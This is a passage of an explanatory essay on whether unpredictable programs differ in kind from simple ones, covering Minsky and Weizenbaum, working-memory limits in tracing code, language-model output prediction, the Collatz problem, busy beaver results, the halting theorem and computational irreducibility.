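# Are programs whose behaviour nobody can predict different in kind from simple programs?

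## What is being claimed about programs nobody can predict?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out on some data. People can work out in their heads what a short program will produce, but they usually can't do this for a long one. Some computer scientists have held that programs nobody can follow are a separate kind, not just longer, that going through the steps of such a program explains nothing about its results, and that the programs worth having are among them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, gave an early version of much of this view in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967). He challenged the saying that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do, which he thought was true in one sense and false in another. To show the difference, he began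 with a program that is easy to understand.

### A program that a reader can follow

The program takes a number X and works out its square root. Besides X it has five variables, R, S, T, U and V. A variable is a named place that holds a value the program can change as it runs. The program first puts a guess of 1 into R. It then divides X by R and stores the result in S, adds R and S to get T, and puts half of T back into R as a better guess. To check the guess, it squares R, stores the square in U, and subtracts U from X to get V, the remaining error. If V is more than 0.001 away from zero, the program repeats the steps from the division onward. Instructions that repeat like this form a loop. Once the error is small enough, the program prints a value, its output, and stops. Minsky credits the method to Isaac Newton, but *A Perfect Square Root Routine*, an article on programming it, says Heron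 of Alexandria had it more than a thousand years earlier.

With X = 2 the variables take these values at the end of each pass through the loop:

| Pass | S | T | R | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.3333 | 2.8333 | 1.4167 | 2.0069 | −0.0069 |
| 3 | 1.4118 | 2.8284 | 1.4142 | 2.000006 | −0.000006 |

A program's state is the values of all its variables at one moment, together with the place it has reached in its instructions. A trace is the full list of states the program passes through on one input, and to trace a program is to work through that list. The table is a shortened trace; a full one would have an entry for each of the twenty instructions the machine carries out in this run.

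After three passes R holds 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places, and the loop ends. The last instruction then prints V, so the user gets the leftover error, about −0.000006, instead of the root. Minsky clearly meant R, since he describes the program as one that computes an approximation to the root. A second online copy of Minsky's essay, which comes with a Korean translation, ends with the same line, but both copies reproduce one revised text, so the mistake may date from after the 1967 printing. Readers can easily miss the mistake because they know what the program is for. Someone who writes down the states one by one will probably catch it, and the trace will also explain why the program returned a number close to zero instead of the root of 2.

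Even for a program this small, a trace explains less than one might hope, because it covers only one input. With X = 0.0001, the loop stops after five passes with R at about 0.032, more than three times the true root of 0.01, because the allowed error of 0.001 is larger than X itself. The trace for 2 does not reveal this problem. It also does not show why the guesses approach the root at all. Minsky grants that explaining this takes mathematical analysis, and that until someone has done it, the program expresses a useful idea that people poorly understand.

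We can learn other facts about the program without tracing it. When X is −2, U never falls below zero because a square is never negative, so V never rises above −2 and the loop runs for ever. Anyone who tried to learn this by tracing would never finish. This is an example of prediction in advance, which means stating a program's output, or some property of it, before the run and with less work than the run takes.

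### Courts of appeal and patches

Minsky's contrasting example was a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote for an MIT dissertation in 1964. Users typed in facts in English and then asked about them. The word "has" was ambiguous because it could mean owning a thing or having it as a part. When a user typed a sentence of the form "x has y", a separate procedure checked whether the stored facts listed y as a part of something, and whether they listed it as something that somebody owned. If only one of these was true, the program used that meaning. If neither was true, it asked for more information. If both were true, the procedure looked for a connection between x and the known owners, or between x and the things with y as a part. If it found exactly one connection, that decided the meaning. Otherwise, the program again asked for more information.

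The program's response to a sentence therefore depended on what the user had typed before it. After the user told it that a chain is part of a bicycle and that John owns a chain, the program could not interpret the statement that a cuckoo clock "has a chain" and asked the user to rephrase. Under the same rules, if the user had not said that John owns a chain, the program would have treated the chain as part of the clock.

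Minsky compared this procedure to an appeal court, which the rest of the program consults when it meets an ambiguity. One such court is easy to understand, but a large program has many, and each can call on the others. The programmer who wrote the rules for these appeals may have only a rough idea of when they will happen in a given run. Minsky thought it meaningless to speak of a sequence of instructions in such programs, and he added that we need computers because we fail to foresee these interactions.

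The second source of trouble is how programs grow. In 1966 Warren Teitelman built PILOT, a system that let a programmer alter a program by typing in advice from outside. He used it on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. His first version broke this rule, so he added advice that made the part of the program that measured progress reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first. He could do this without knowing much about how that part worked.

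His rule is correct, but only because the puzzle has as many missionaries as cannibals, so a surplus of missionaries on one bank means a shortage on the other. Someone who later changed the puzzle to three missionaries and two cannibals would find the program rejecting safe positions, and might not know where to look for the cause. Minsky described a different failure, in which another programmer might alter the program so that some positions never reach the progress-measuring part, and a missionary dies despite the advice. The programmer could then study the whole program and repair it properly, or describe the bad case and add one more piece of advice. When a program grows by such "partly understood" patches, to adapt Minsky's phrase, its author loses track of the details, can no longer predict what will happen, and begins to "hope instead of know". Minsky expected this to get worse as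 several people worked on one program from different terminals, because none of them would understand all of it. If their patches began to interfere with one another, perhaps nobody could fix it.

This is thin evidence. Minsky writes that some big programs had already reached this condition, but he names none and reports no measurements. He offers only the testimony of an experienced programmer and a plausible account of how people stop understanding such programs.

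He welcomed this, because a program that does things its author did not foresee was his answer to people who thought computers incapable of originality. His MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum was troubled by it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) distinguished programs that rest on an explicit theory from "enormous patchworks" of programming techniques, on which he said governments and armies relied. His examples of programs based on theory included Dendral, which worked on chemistry, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who rejects one of Mathlab's results must be disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, whereas a patchwork has no comparable theory for its user to dispute.

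Weizenbaum distinguishes programs with a theory behind them from programs without one, whatever their length. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, later drew another distinction, between "do now" programs, whose programmer has to imagine everything that will happen from one moment to the next, and "do if needed" programs. A "do if needed" program consists of rules that apply themselves whenever their conditions arise, such as a rule that a certain sort of gap between the present situation and the goal calls for a certain method. The programmer need not anticipate when a rule will apply, and the program could solve problems in ways the programmer had not foreseen. By this test, a program of a few dozen rules could count as unpredictable even if a very long list of plain commands did not.

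### Five statements in one claim

The claim about unpredictable programs is easier to examine in pieces:

1. Some programs have more variables than a mind can hold.
2. Their output therefore cannot be predicted.
3. Tracing them does not explain their output.
4. Useful programs are of this sort.
5. Hence they differ in kind from simple programs.

Minsky never states the claim this way, and he doesn't go so far as to say that tracing is useless. He comes closest when he remarks that an advanced program is "nothing but" a set of rules in the way that a house is nothing but an arrangement of building materials. The statements are worth separating because some of them can be true even if others are false.

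The claim that some programs are too complex to follow in one's head is largely a matter for psychology. Experiments in which readers lose their place once more than a few values are changing would support it. The basic claim is hardly in doubt, since many people would want paper to keep track of the six variables in the square-root program. It would matter less if practised readers turned out to group many variables into a few familiar units, because the number of variables would then be a poor measure of difficulty.

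The step from "too many variables" to "cannot be predicted" is far easier to challenge. A program that sorts a million names alphabetically handles more values than anyone can keep in mind, but anyone can predict that it will put Aaron before Zoe. So a large number of variables does not by itself rule out every useful prediction. A tiny program whose output nobody could predict would also weaken the inference, by showing that unpredictability does not require many variables. Large programs would support the inference if nobody could establish anything worth knowing about them before running them.

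The test of a trace is whether a person can use it to say why the program produced this output and not another, and what a different input would have changed. The misprinted V is evidence against the claim that traces never explain anything. But the same trace left the method itself unexplained, in a program with only six variables. So if traces of large programs fail to explain, size may not be the reason.

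A single valuable program that surprises its programmers is enough to show that some useful programs are unpredictable, but the stronger claim that all of them are is false, because an accountant can check some payroll programs by hand. The word "predict" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks a program for the square root of 7,391 does not know the digits beforehand, but does know that the answer will be a square root. Minsky himself observed that a programmer may have a range of acceptable answers in mind and be content with any result inside it. An unforeseen answer within a foreseen range is a mild sort of unpredictability, and evidence for it does not show that programmers have no idea what their useful programs will produce.

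Finally, a difference in kind needs a boundary. It might be a size at which methods that work on smaller programs stop working, or a property that every program on one side has and none on the other does. A gradual decline in understanding as programs grow would count against such a boundary, as would programs that change sides when their readers learn something. Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, that incomprehensibility depends on what people want to do with a system and the standards by which they judge it, and does not belong to the system as colour belongs to an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

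Rosenberg's best case is MACSYMA, an extremely large program for solving problems in integral calculus. She held that people could use the mathematics it embodied to understand the program and detect its mistakes, without following its code. She thought that learning such a theory of a system's behaviour was a more realistic way to understand it than tracing the code, and that the theory also lets people predict output. She argued from examples, not tests with users, and conceded that knowing the theory does not tell anyone how to repair the code. But if one person can understand a program for one purpose while another cannot for a different purpose, then length alone does not make a program different in kind.

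### Unpredictable to whom?

The word "unpredictable" doesn't specify who is predicting or with what, as Rosenberg's clerks and analysts illustrate. A program may be unpredictable to a particular person, such as a programmer who inherited it without notes, and training or a few weeks of study may change that. A programmer whose own program has been patched many times is often in this position, since Minsky allowed that such a programmer could still choose to understand the whole program and fix it properly.

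A program may also be unpredictable to any person, however able and patient, because of limits that all human minds share. Minsky's program with many authors suggests this kind of unpredictability, but although none of them understands it alone, they might be able to predict it together. Even if no person could predict what a program will do, another program might, for instance by checking all the possible states or by finding a proof. People could then obtain a prediction that they could not work out themselves.

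The strongest reading is "unpredictable by any method", meaning that no procedure, human or mechanical, gets to the result with substantially less work than running the program. This is a claim about computation, so Minsky's evidence that programmers struggle can't establish it. That evidence bears only on the two weaker readings, which describe a relation between a program and the people trying to predict it. The relation can change while the program stays the same. Someone who wants unpredictability to mark a difference in the programs themselves needs a result about methods, and would also have to specify whether only the exact output is unpredictable or every useful property of it is too.

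## How much of a running program can a person keep in mind?

Anyone who traces the square-root program mentally has to remember R while dividing X by it, and then remember S while adding R to it. They hold these values in working memory, the small store that keeps items available during reasoning. Everyone's working memory is limited, so if some programs are too complex for anyone to follow, those limits are a likely reason.

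Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, popularised the idea that people can hold about seven units in mind at a time. A unit can be a chunk, a group of items that a person treats as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press article on later research, gives the example of a baker who thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single step. Similarly, a programmer who knows Heron's method can treat its division, addition and halving as one operation, "improve the guess". Later estimates are lower. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review article, puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults, though Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, were still experimenting to find out why some methods give four and others seven.

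Chunks vary in size, so we can't work out from these numbers how many variables a person can follow. But treating several things as one chunk hides how they are related. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with velocity. Someone who reads a speed off a dial has one quantity to think about instead of a distance and a time, but can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if the time were longer. Similarly, a reader who sees only "improve the guess" can follow the loop easily but may overlook a wrong instruction inside the chunk.

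### Reasoning about four variables at once

To measure how many variables people can relate to one another, researchers have to stop them from chunking. Halford, Baker and colleagues (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005) did this with unfamiliar problems about statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Thirty academic staff and graduate students, all used to this sort of data, saw bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to complete a written description to match each graph.

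Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is an interaction between two variables. If the difference between carrot and chocolate also depended on whether the cake had icing, the interaction would involve three. A person can't check a description of such an interaction by considering the variables separately.

Each variable had two values, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars. Problems with more variables might therefore have been harder only because there was more to read. To guard against this, Halford and colleagues compared one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that had the same total number of bars and about as many words. They compared four variables with three in the same way.

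Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables the participants did no better than chance. They also became less confident. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying of the four-variable problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Halford concluded there that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and couldn't understand a world with five. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because it was designed to keep people from breaking a problem into parts. A mathematician working in five dimensions can write down equations and deal with them a piece at a time.

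Programs are usually already divided into parts. Andrews and colleagues explain that, in Halford's theory, the difficulty of a task with many steps depends on how many variables a person must relate in its hardest step, not on the total amount of processing. Adding two numbers relates three variables, the two numbers and their sum. The square-root program has six variables, but none of its instructions relates more than three. The same could be true of a program with a million instructions. A limit of four variables therefore doesn't prevent anyone from carrying out a long program one instruction at a time. The limit matters when someone asks how several variables jointly produce a result, such as how Raphael's question-answering program interprets the word "has".

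Andrews and colleagues tested whether the number of variables in a problem's hardest step predicts how difficult people find it. They gave 83 people, 43 of whom had had a stroke, a puzzle in which players move four disks between three poles. The number of variables was a good guide to difficulty, but it overlapped with the number of moves needed, so this experiment doesn't show that more moves don't also make a problem harder.

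### Tracing code without notes

Remembering the values of variables is a different task from relating them. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) tested how well people remember values. They recruited participants online who could trace simple Python programs and agreed to take no notes. In the first of four experiments, 15 participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value for every name in a random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 pairs when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more with both kinds of name. Since nobody could score above ten, the test may have underestimated those with the best memories.

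In the next experiment, participants had to calculate as well as remember. They saw a program one line at a time, and each line set a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. The line disappeared once the participant typed in the new variable's value. The program had 11 lines, and a mistake ended the run. On average, participants reached line 7.9, which Crichton and colleagues took to mean that people could keep about six variables in memory while calculating.

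The participants made 101 mistakes, and 53 of them could be explained by swapping one variable for another. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who gives 1 for x − b has probably used t in place of b. The other 48 looked like arithmetic errors. Those tended to come around line 3 or 4, while the typical swap came at line 7, as one would expect if memory was filling up. But the method of sorting the mistakes probably exaggerates this pattern. Later in a program there are more variables, so an arithmetic error is more likely to match a possible swap by accident.

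*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) provides better evidence about swaps. Oberauer showed students lists of two to eight words and asked which word had appeared in a particular position. The students made more mistakes as the lists got longer, but when they were wrong, they nearly always chose another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost the link between word and position, which Oberauer calls a binding. A person tracing a program can likewise remember that 6 and 13 are among the current values but forget which variable has which. This mistake is hard to notice because the wrong value also occurs in the program.

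Crichton and colleagues also studied the order in which people read code. They gave 12 participants whole programs but blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer. People read from the top, as a computer would, in 45% of trials, and in the rest they started at the last line and looked up values as they needed them. The researchers treated a return to an earlier line as a sign of forgetting, and people who started at the end returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. They went back mostly to lines that combined two variables, presumably because they had to remember which calculations they had left unfinished.

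This doesn't prove that reading from the end is worse. Someone who breaks off a calculation to look up a value has to come back to it, so some of the returns are part of the strategy rather than failures of memory. The participants also chose their own strategies, and forgetful people may have preferred to look things up. In the last experiment, the researchers split the programs into functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can use, and showed participants one function at a time. The two strategies then led to about the same number of returns.

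### Why the limits are different

In the first of the tracing experiments, each pair was independent of the others. A participant who forgot x could still remember t, and each question required only one value. In the problems about cakes, participants had to consider all the variables together, and anyone who lost track of one could no longer make sense of the whole description. This helps to explain how the same person might remember seven values but fail to reason about five.

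But some of the gap may come from how researchers test memory. Crichton and colleagues suggest that their figure was high because they gave people nothing else to do between seeing the pairs and recalling them. Psychologists get figures closer to three or four when they stop people from silently repeating what they have seen.

Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that the limits on memory and on reasoning are related. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015) tested both abilities in nearly 800 twins and siblings, most of them teenagers, for *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48, which means that differences in one score account for about 23% of the variation in the other. So people who are good at storing values tend to be good at relating them, but there are many exceptions.

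### Does understanding drop suddenly?

Average performance in Halford's study fell from competent answers at three variables to guesswork at five. Those points are only two steps apart, and an average over 30 people can't show whether each person's performance fell all at once or steeply but gradually. The results for memory look gradual. The participants who traced disappearing lines stopped, on average, anywhere from line 4 to line 11, and they made no mistakes in more than a quarter of the runs. Oberauer's students also made more errors as the lists grew. None of these results points to a number of variables at which everyone can no longer follow a program.

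Software engineers have looked for a limit in the code itself. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For ordinary code this is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The square-root program makes one decision, whether to repeat the loop, so it scores 2. McCabe suggested 10 as a reasonable upper limit. He meant this as practical advice to programmers and had not measured a point at which readers stop understanding.

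McCabe's measure misses much of what makes code hard to trace. The programs with disappearing lines contained no decisions, so they had the lowest possible score of 1, yet people still went wrong at about the eighth line. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* describes a 22-line program that does little more than raise a vehicle's speed up to a maximum, which Feitelson considers very easy. He contrasts it with 11 lines that count the 1s in binary data by looking up each half-byte in a table. He considers this code hard, and readers who don't know its operations will find it impenetrable. But it needs only one loop, so by the measure it would be about as simple as the vehicle program.

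Variable names also affect how well people understand code. Feitelson describes an experiment he ran with Avidan, in which some readers saw six real functions with their original variable names and others saw them with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, readers with the original names weren't significantly faster, and they made all the mistakes, apparently because the names misled them. Changing a name doesn't change the number of decisions, so both versions get the same score on McCabe's measure. A high score may still be a useful warning, but 10 can't be the limit of human understanding if readers fail to understand code that scores 1.

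### What pencil and paper change

People don't have to keep a program in their heads. Most of those who failed at the eighth line could have finished all 11 if they had written down each value. They would then have needed to remember only the one or two values in the current instruction, and it would hardly have mattered whether the program had ten variables or ten thousand.

Paper doesn't make people much faster, however. At one step a second, a billion simple steps take about 32 years without sleep, or 95 years of eight-hour days. A modern computer can do them in roughly a second. A person who made only one mistake in a million steps would also make about a thousand mistakes in that many steps, and any of them could spoil the result.

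Someone who traced a whole program on paper would have run it themselves, very slowly. That saves no work, so even a perfect trace isn't a prediction. Being unable to trace a program therefore doesn't show that a person can't predict what it will do.

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion has two variables, one for the current number and one for the running total, and repeats its loop a billion times. Nobody will trace it by hand, but a person can find its output with one multiplication. Pairing 1 with a billion, 2 with 999,999,999 and so on gives 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001, so the output is 500,000,000,500,000,000. You can't tell from the number of variables which programs have such a shortcut, since some programs with a single variable are hard to predict.

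So a program that nobody can keep in mind can sometimes still be predicted. Often, though, a programmer knows of no shortcut and has to trace the program, getting only as far as memory and time allow. Minsky's programmer with a heavily patched program is in this position. If seeing the shortcut means relating many variables at once, it may also be hard to find, for the same reason Halford's participants struggled.

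### Language models as tracers

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also try to work out what a program will print without running it. Its memory is very different from a person's, so testing it is a way to check whether only humans have trouble with long traces.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models from four families on 371 programs, giving them the code and an input but no tools. The best score for predicting the output was 93.0% when the input led to a shorter trace and 77.0% when it led to a longer one. The best scores were lower when the models had to give the values of variables at a point partway through the run, at 65.5% and 63.5% depending on the kind of checkpoint.

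They also made 2,397 comparisons in which a model was given the same Python program twice, once with an input that produced a short trace and once with an input that produced a long one. In 528 of these the model was right on the short trace and wrong on the long one, and in 147 the reverse. The longer traces were clearly harder, but as Chen and colleagues point out, changing the input changes other things besides length, so this doesn't prove that length was the cause. After adjusting for other factors, they found no evidence that models made more errors when they had more state to track. If that holds up, models would differ in this respect from people, who begin to mix up variables after six or seven.

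The number of decisions a program makes also seems to matter. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) compared the accuracy of 14 models on short Python functions, counting the decisions each function made on the way to its output. Accuracy fell significantly for most of the models as the count rose to three, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did no worse.

Models do much better when they can write down their steps. *CWM* (2025) reports how CWM, an open language model for research on code, performed on a standard set of short functions. It got about 67% right when it had to answer at once, 88% when it wrote out a full trace, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language first. Written steps help the model somewhat as paper helps a person, although extra computation may account for some of the gain.

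Writing things down doesn't prevent slips. *DuET* (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, follow informal descriptions of programs, and found that this worked for traces of up to about 100 steps. The paper explains the decline beyond that by noting that a single mistake can ruin everything after it. If a tracer gets each step right with probability p, and one error is enough to spoil the answer, the chance of a correct answer after n steps is pⁿ. When p is 99.9%, that chance is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A tracer that slips a tenth as often can go about ten times as far with the same chance of success.

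This is a simplification, since some errors don't affect the output and a careful tracer may catch others. But it applies to a person with a pencil as much as to a model, and it implies that accuracy declines steadily, with no particular length at which tracing stops working. No experiment described here tested people and models on the same programs, so their limits can't be compared directly. The models' successes also don't amount to prediction in advance. CWM wrote an average of 1,164 tokens, or pieces of text, to work out the output of a short function, and a large model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce each token, which is far more work than running the function.

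## Can a very small program be unpredictable?

One of the shortest programs that nobody can fully predict has a single variable, which holds a whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it. If it is odd, the program triples it and adds 1. The program repeats this step, called the Collatz rule, until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, the values are 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the program stops after 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and the values rise as high as 9,232.

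| Start | Steps to reach 1 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 24 |
| 25 | 23 | 88 |
| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |
| 29 | 18 | 88 |
| 30 | 18 | 160 |
| 31 | 106 | 9,232 |

Whether this program is predictable depends on what we want to know about it. If we want to know its final value, the prediction "1" has been right for every number tested. Barina has checked every starting number below 2^71, about 2.4 × 10^21 (cited in Angeltveit 2026, *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*). *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans 2025) describes a method that can test random numbers of up to ten billion digits on an ordinary PC. But nobody has proved that every number reaches 1, so some untested number might grow for ever or get caught in a different loop. Angeltveit thinks a proof is out of reach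 with current techniques.

If the program prints the number of steps instead, no known formula gives the answer. A rough estimate treats each value as odd or even at random, with equal chances. The program halves even numbers, and it triples odd numbers and then always halves them, which multiplies them by about 1.5. One move of each sort leaves about three-quarters of the original number, and at that rate a number near 27 should need about 34 steps. The eight numbers in the table average 39 steps, but none of them comes within ten steps of the estimate.

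We can also know some things about a run for certain. Any number except 1 that is one more than a multiple of 4, such as 29, falls below its starting value within three steps. If we write the number as 4k + 1, tripling it and adding 1 gives 12k + 4, and halving that twice gives 3k + 1, which is smaller than 4k + 1. Even numbers fall at the first step, so we know that about three-quarters of all starting numbers fall below their starting value. Elsenhans explains that people who test every number in order can skip these, because a number that falls below its start joins the path of a smaller number that has already passed the test.

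The same trick works for longer runs of steps. The last ten binary digits of a number determine what happens over its next ten halvings, so a program can look up their combined effect and apply it all at once. It still has to work through the sequence, but it can do so ten halvings at a time. So calling the Collatz program unpredictable means little without specifying whether that refers to its final value, its exact number of steps or something vaguer.

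### The busy beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a contest between very small programs, which can be used to study how small an unpredictable program can be. The programs are Turing machines, named after Alan Turing's model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It also has a few internal settings called states, although the machine's full state includes its tape as well. For each combination of state and symbol, one instruction fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A five-state machine therefore has ten instructions.

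Radó wanted to know how long such a machine can run, starting on a tape of 0s, and still stop. Mathematicians write S(n) for the longest run of any n-state machine that stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can run it in moments. Showing that no five-state machine stops later was harder, because it meant proving that every machine still running after that many steps would run for ever.

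There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in ten instructions. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) reduced these to 181,385,789 machines, mainly by filling in an instruction only when a run reached it, so they didn't have to examine variants of instructions that a machine never uses. They then applied programs called deciders, each of which can settle whether the machines in some large family stop. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. The argument that the square-root program runs for ever on −2 worked the same way.

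None of the deciders worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, takes more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps to settle into an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop just by running it. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument in 2024. According to BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026), contributors began translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and finished in July 2026.

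Experts had not expected this. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. People have since found better methods for predicting the same machines.

A sixth state adds only two instructions, but the six-state problem is still open. BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 machines on 30 October 2026 that nobody had proved either halt or run forever, down from 1,326 at the end of 2025. The figures count two machines as one if deciding whether one halts also decides it for the other. Nobody independently checks the lists before they appear. The wiki's September newsletter attributes much of the recent progress to AI solvers.

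Better deciders may deal with many of the 608, but some involve problems very like Collatz's. A machine called Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half the number to itself, rounding down, to get 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the list contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, this becomes less likely as the list grows, so researchers expect Antihydra to run for ever. As BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains, nobody can establish S(6) without settling whether Antihydra stops.

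The six-state record holder does stop, but it runs for too long for anyone to see it happen. In 2022, as Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Pavel Kropitz showed that S(6) is greater than a tower of fifteen tens, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The record since June 2025 is a tower in which the number of tens is itself too large to write out. Researchers find such results by proving rules that cover enormous stretches of a run at once. So people can prove in advance that a program will stop, even if it takes an extremely long time.

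Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 25 settings that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine stops only if it finds a counterexample. To predict whether it stops, someone would have to settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

### What the theorems rule out

The busy beaver researchers needed many deciders because no single decider works for every program. This follows from the halting theorem, which goes back to Turing's work in 1936. The theorem is that no method can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

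To prove this, suppose that there is such a method and call it H. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the answer is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "it runs for ever", D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it loops for ever if H's output is that D will stop, and stops if H's output is that D will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no method can always be right about whether a program will stop.

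The theorem also implies that no method can compute S(n) in the busy beaver contest for every n. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any machine stops on an empty tape. We would run an n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still going, it would never stop. But the theorem shows that no method can decide this for every machine.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else that programs do. He proved that if a property concerns only a program's input and output, and some programs have it while others don't, no method can tell correctly for every program whether it has that property. One such property is giving the square root of every positive number. We can put any program P in front of a working square-root program, so that the square-root part starts only after P stops. The combined program gives square roots if P stops and gives nothing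 if it doesn't. A method that could recognise every square-root program could therefore decide whether P stops. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as how many variables it has, which anyone can count.

For programs that are sure to stop, the relevant result is the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of problems that a machine can solve in about n² × (log n)² steps, where n is the size of the input, but that no machine can solve in about n² steps. They infer that a program able to run all other programs can't be replaced by a much faster one that gives all the same results. So nobody can build a general predictor that is much faster than every program it predicts.

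These theorems prove that every method fails on some program, but that program can differ from method to method, so they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. For any one program and input, either a method that always answers "it stops" or one that always answers "it runs for ever" must be right. We may not know which, but the halting theorem doesn't prevent us from finding out. The proof also fails if H may answer "don't know", which lets deciders be reliable without covering every machine.

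Zwirn and Delahaye make a similar point about speed. The fastest way to produce any one fixed result is a program that prints it, so the question of whether a process has a shortcut has to cover an unlimited range of cases, such as its nth step for every n.

Some results do concern particular programs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that it never stops. Researchers have since claimed that much smaller machines have the same property. Most mathematicians would still confidently predict that the 748-state machine will run for ever, and someone who accepted stronger axioms could prove it.

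### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many particular processes have no shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n of them. Zwirn and Delahaye think this definition is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every step and correct the result at the end. It would never go through the original steps, but it wouldn't save any work, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a shortcut.

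Their formal version allows for such detours. Let f(n) be the result after n steps, and let T(n) be the time the most efficient step-by-step program takes to reach it. The process is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n has to produce, in order, a series of intermediate results from which a single fixed program can quickly recover f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). "Quickly" means that the recovery time becomes a vanishing fraction of T(n)/n, the average time per step, as n grows.

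Zwirn and Delahaye prove from this definition that no program computing f(n) for all n can be more than a constant factor faster than the step-by-step program. They have to allow a constant factor because a Turing machine with more symbols can do the work of several steps in one. They rejected a simpler definition, that no faster method exists, because it would have included processes that a program could compute just as slowly by an entirely different route. They wanted irreducibility to mean that every route is roughly the same.

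An exact definition doesn't guarantee that anything meets it. Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates for irreducible processes but did not prove that any specific process is irreducible. At least one of their candidates, the series of powers of 2 written in decimal, has a shortcut. We can reach 2^64 by starting from 2 and squaring six times (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), instead of starting from 1 and doubling 64 times. For large powers, a program that combines squaring with a fast method of multiplication takes much less time than one that keeps doubling.

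This example also shows that notation can affect how predictable a program seems. In binary, 2^n is a 1 followed by n zeros, which is easy to predict. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites an argument by Reisinger and colleagues that whether a problem seems irreducible depends on how we represent it.

### Rule 110 and Rule 30

Wolfram studied irreducibility mainly in elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and all the cells update at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

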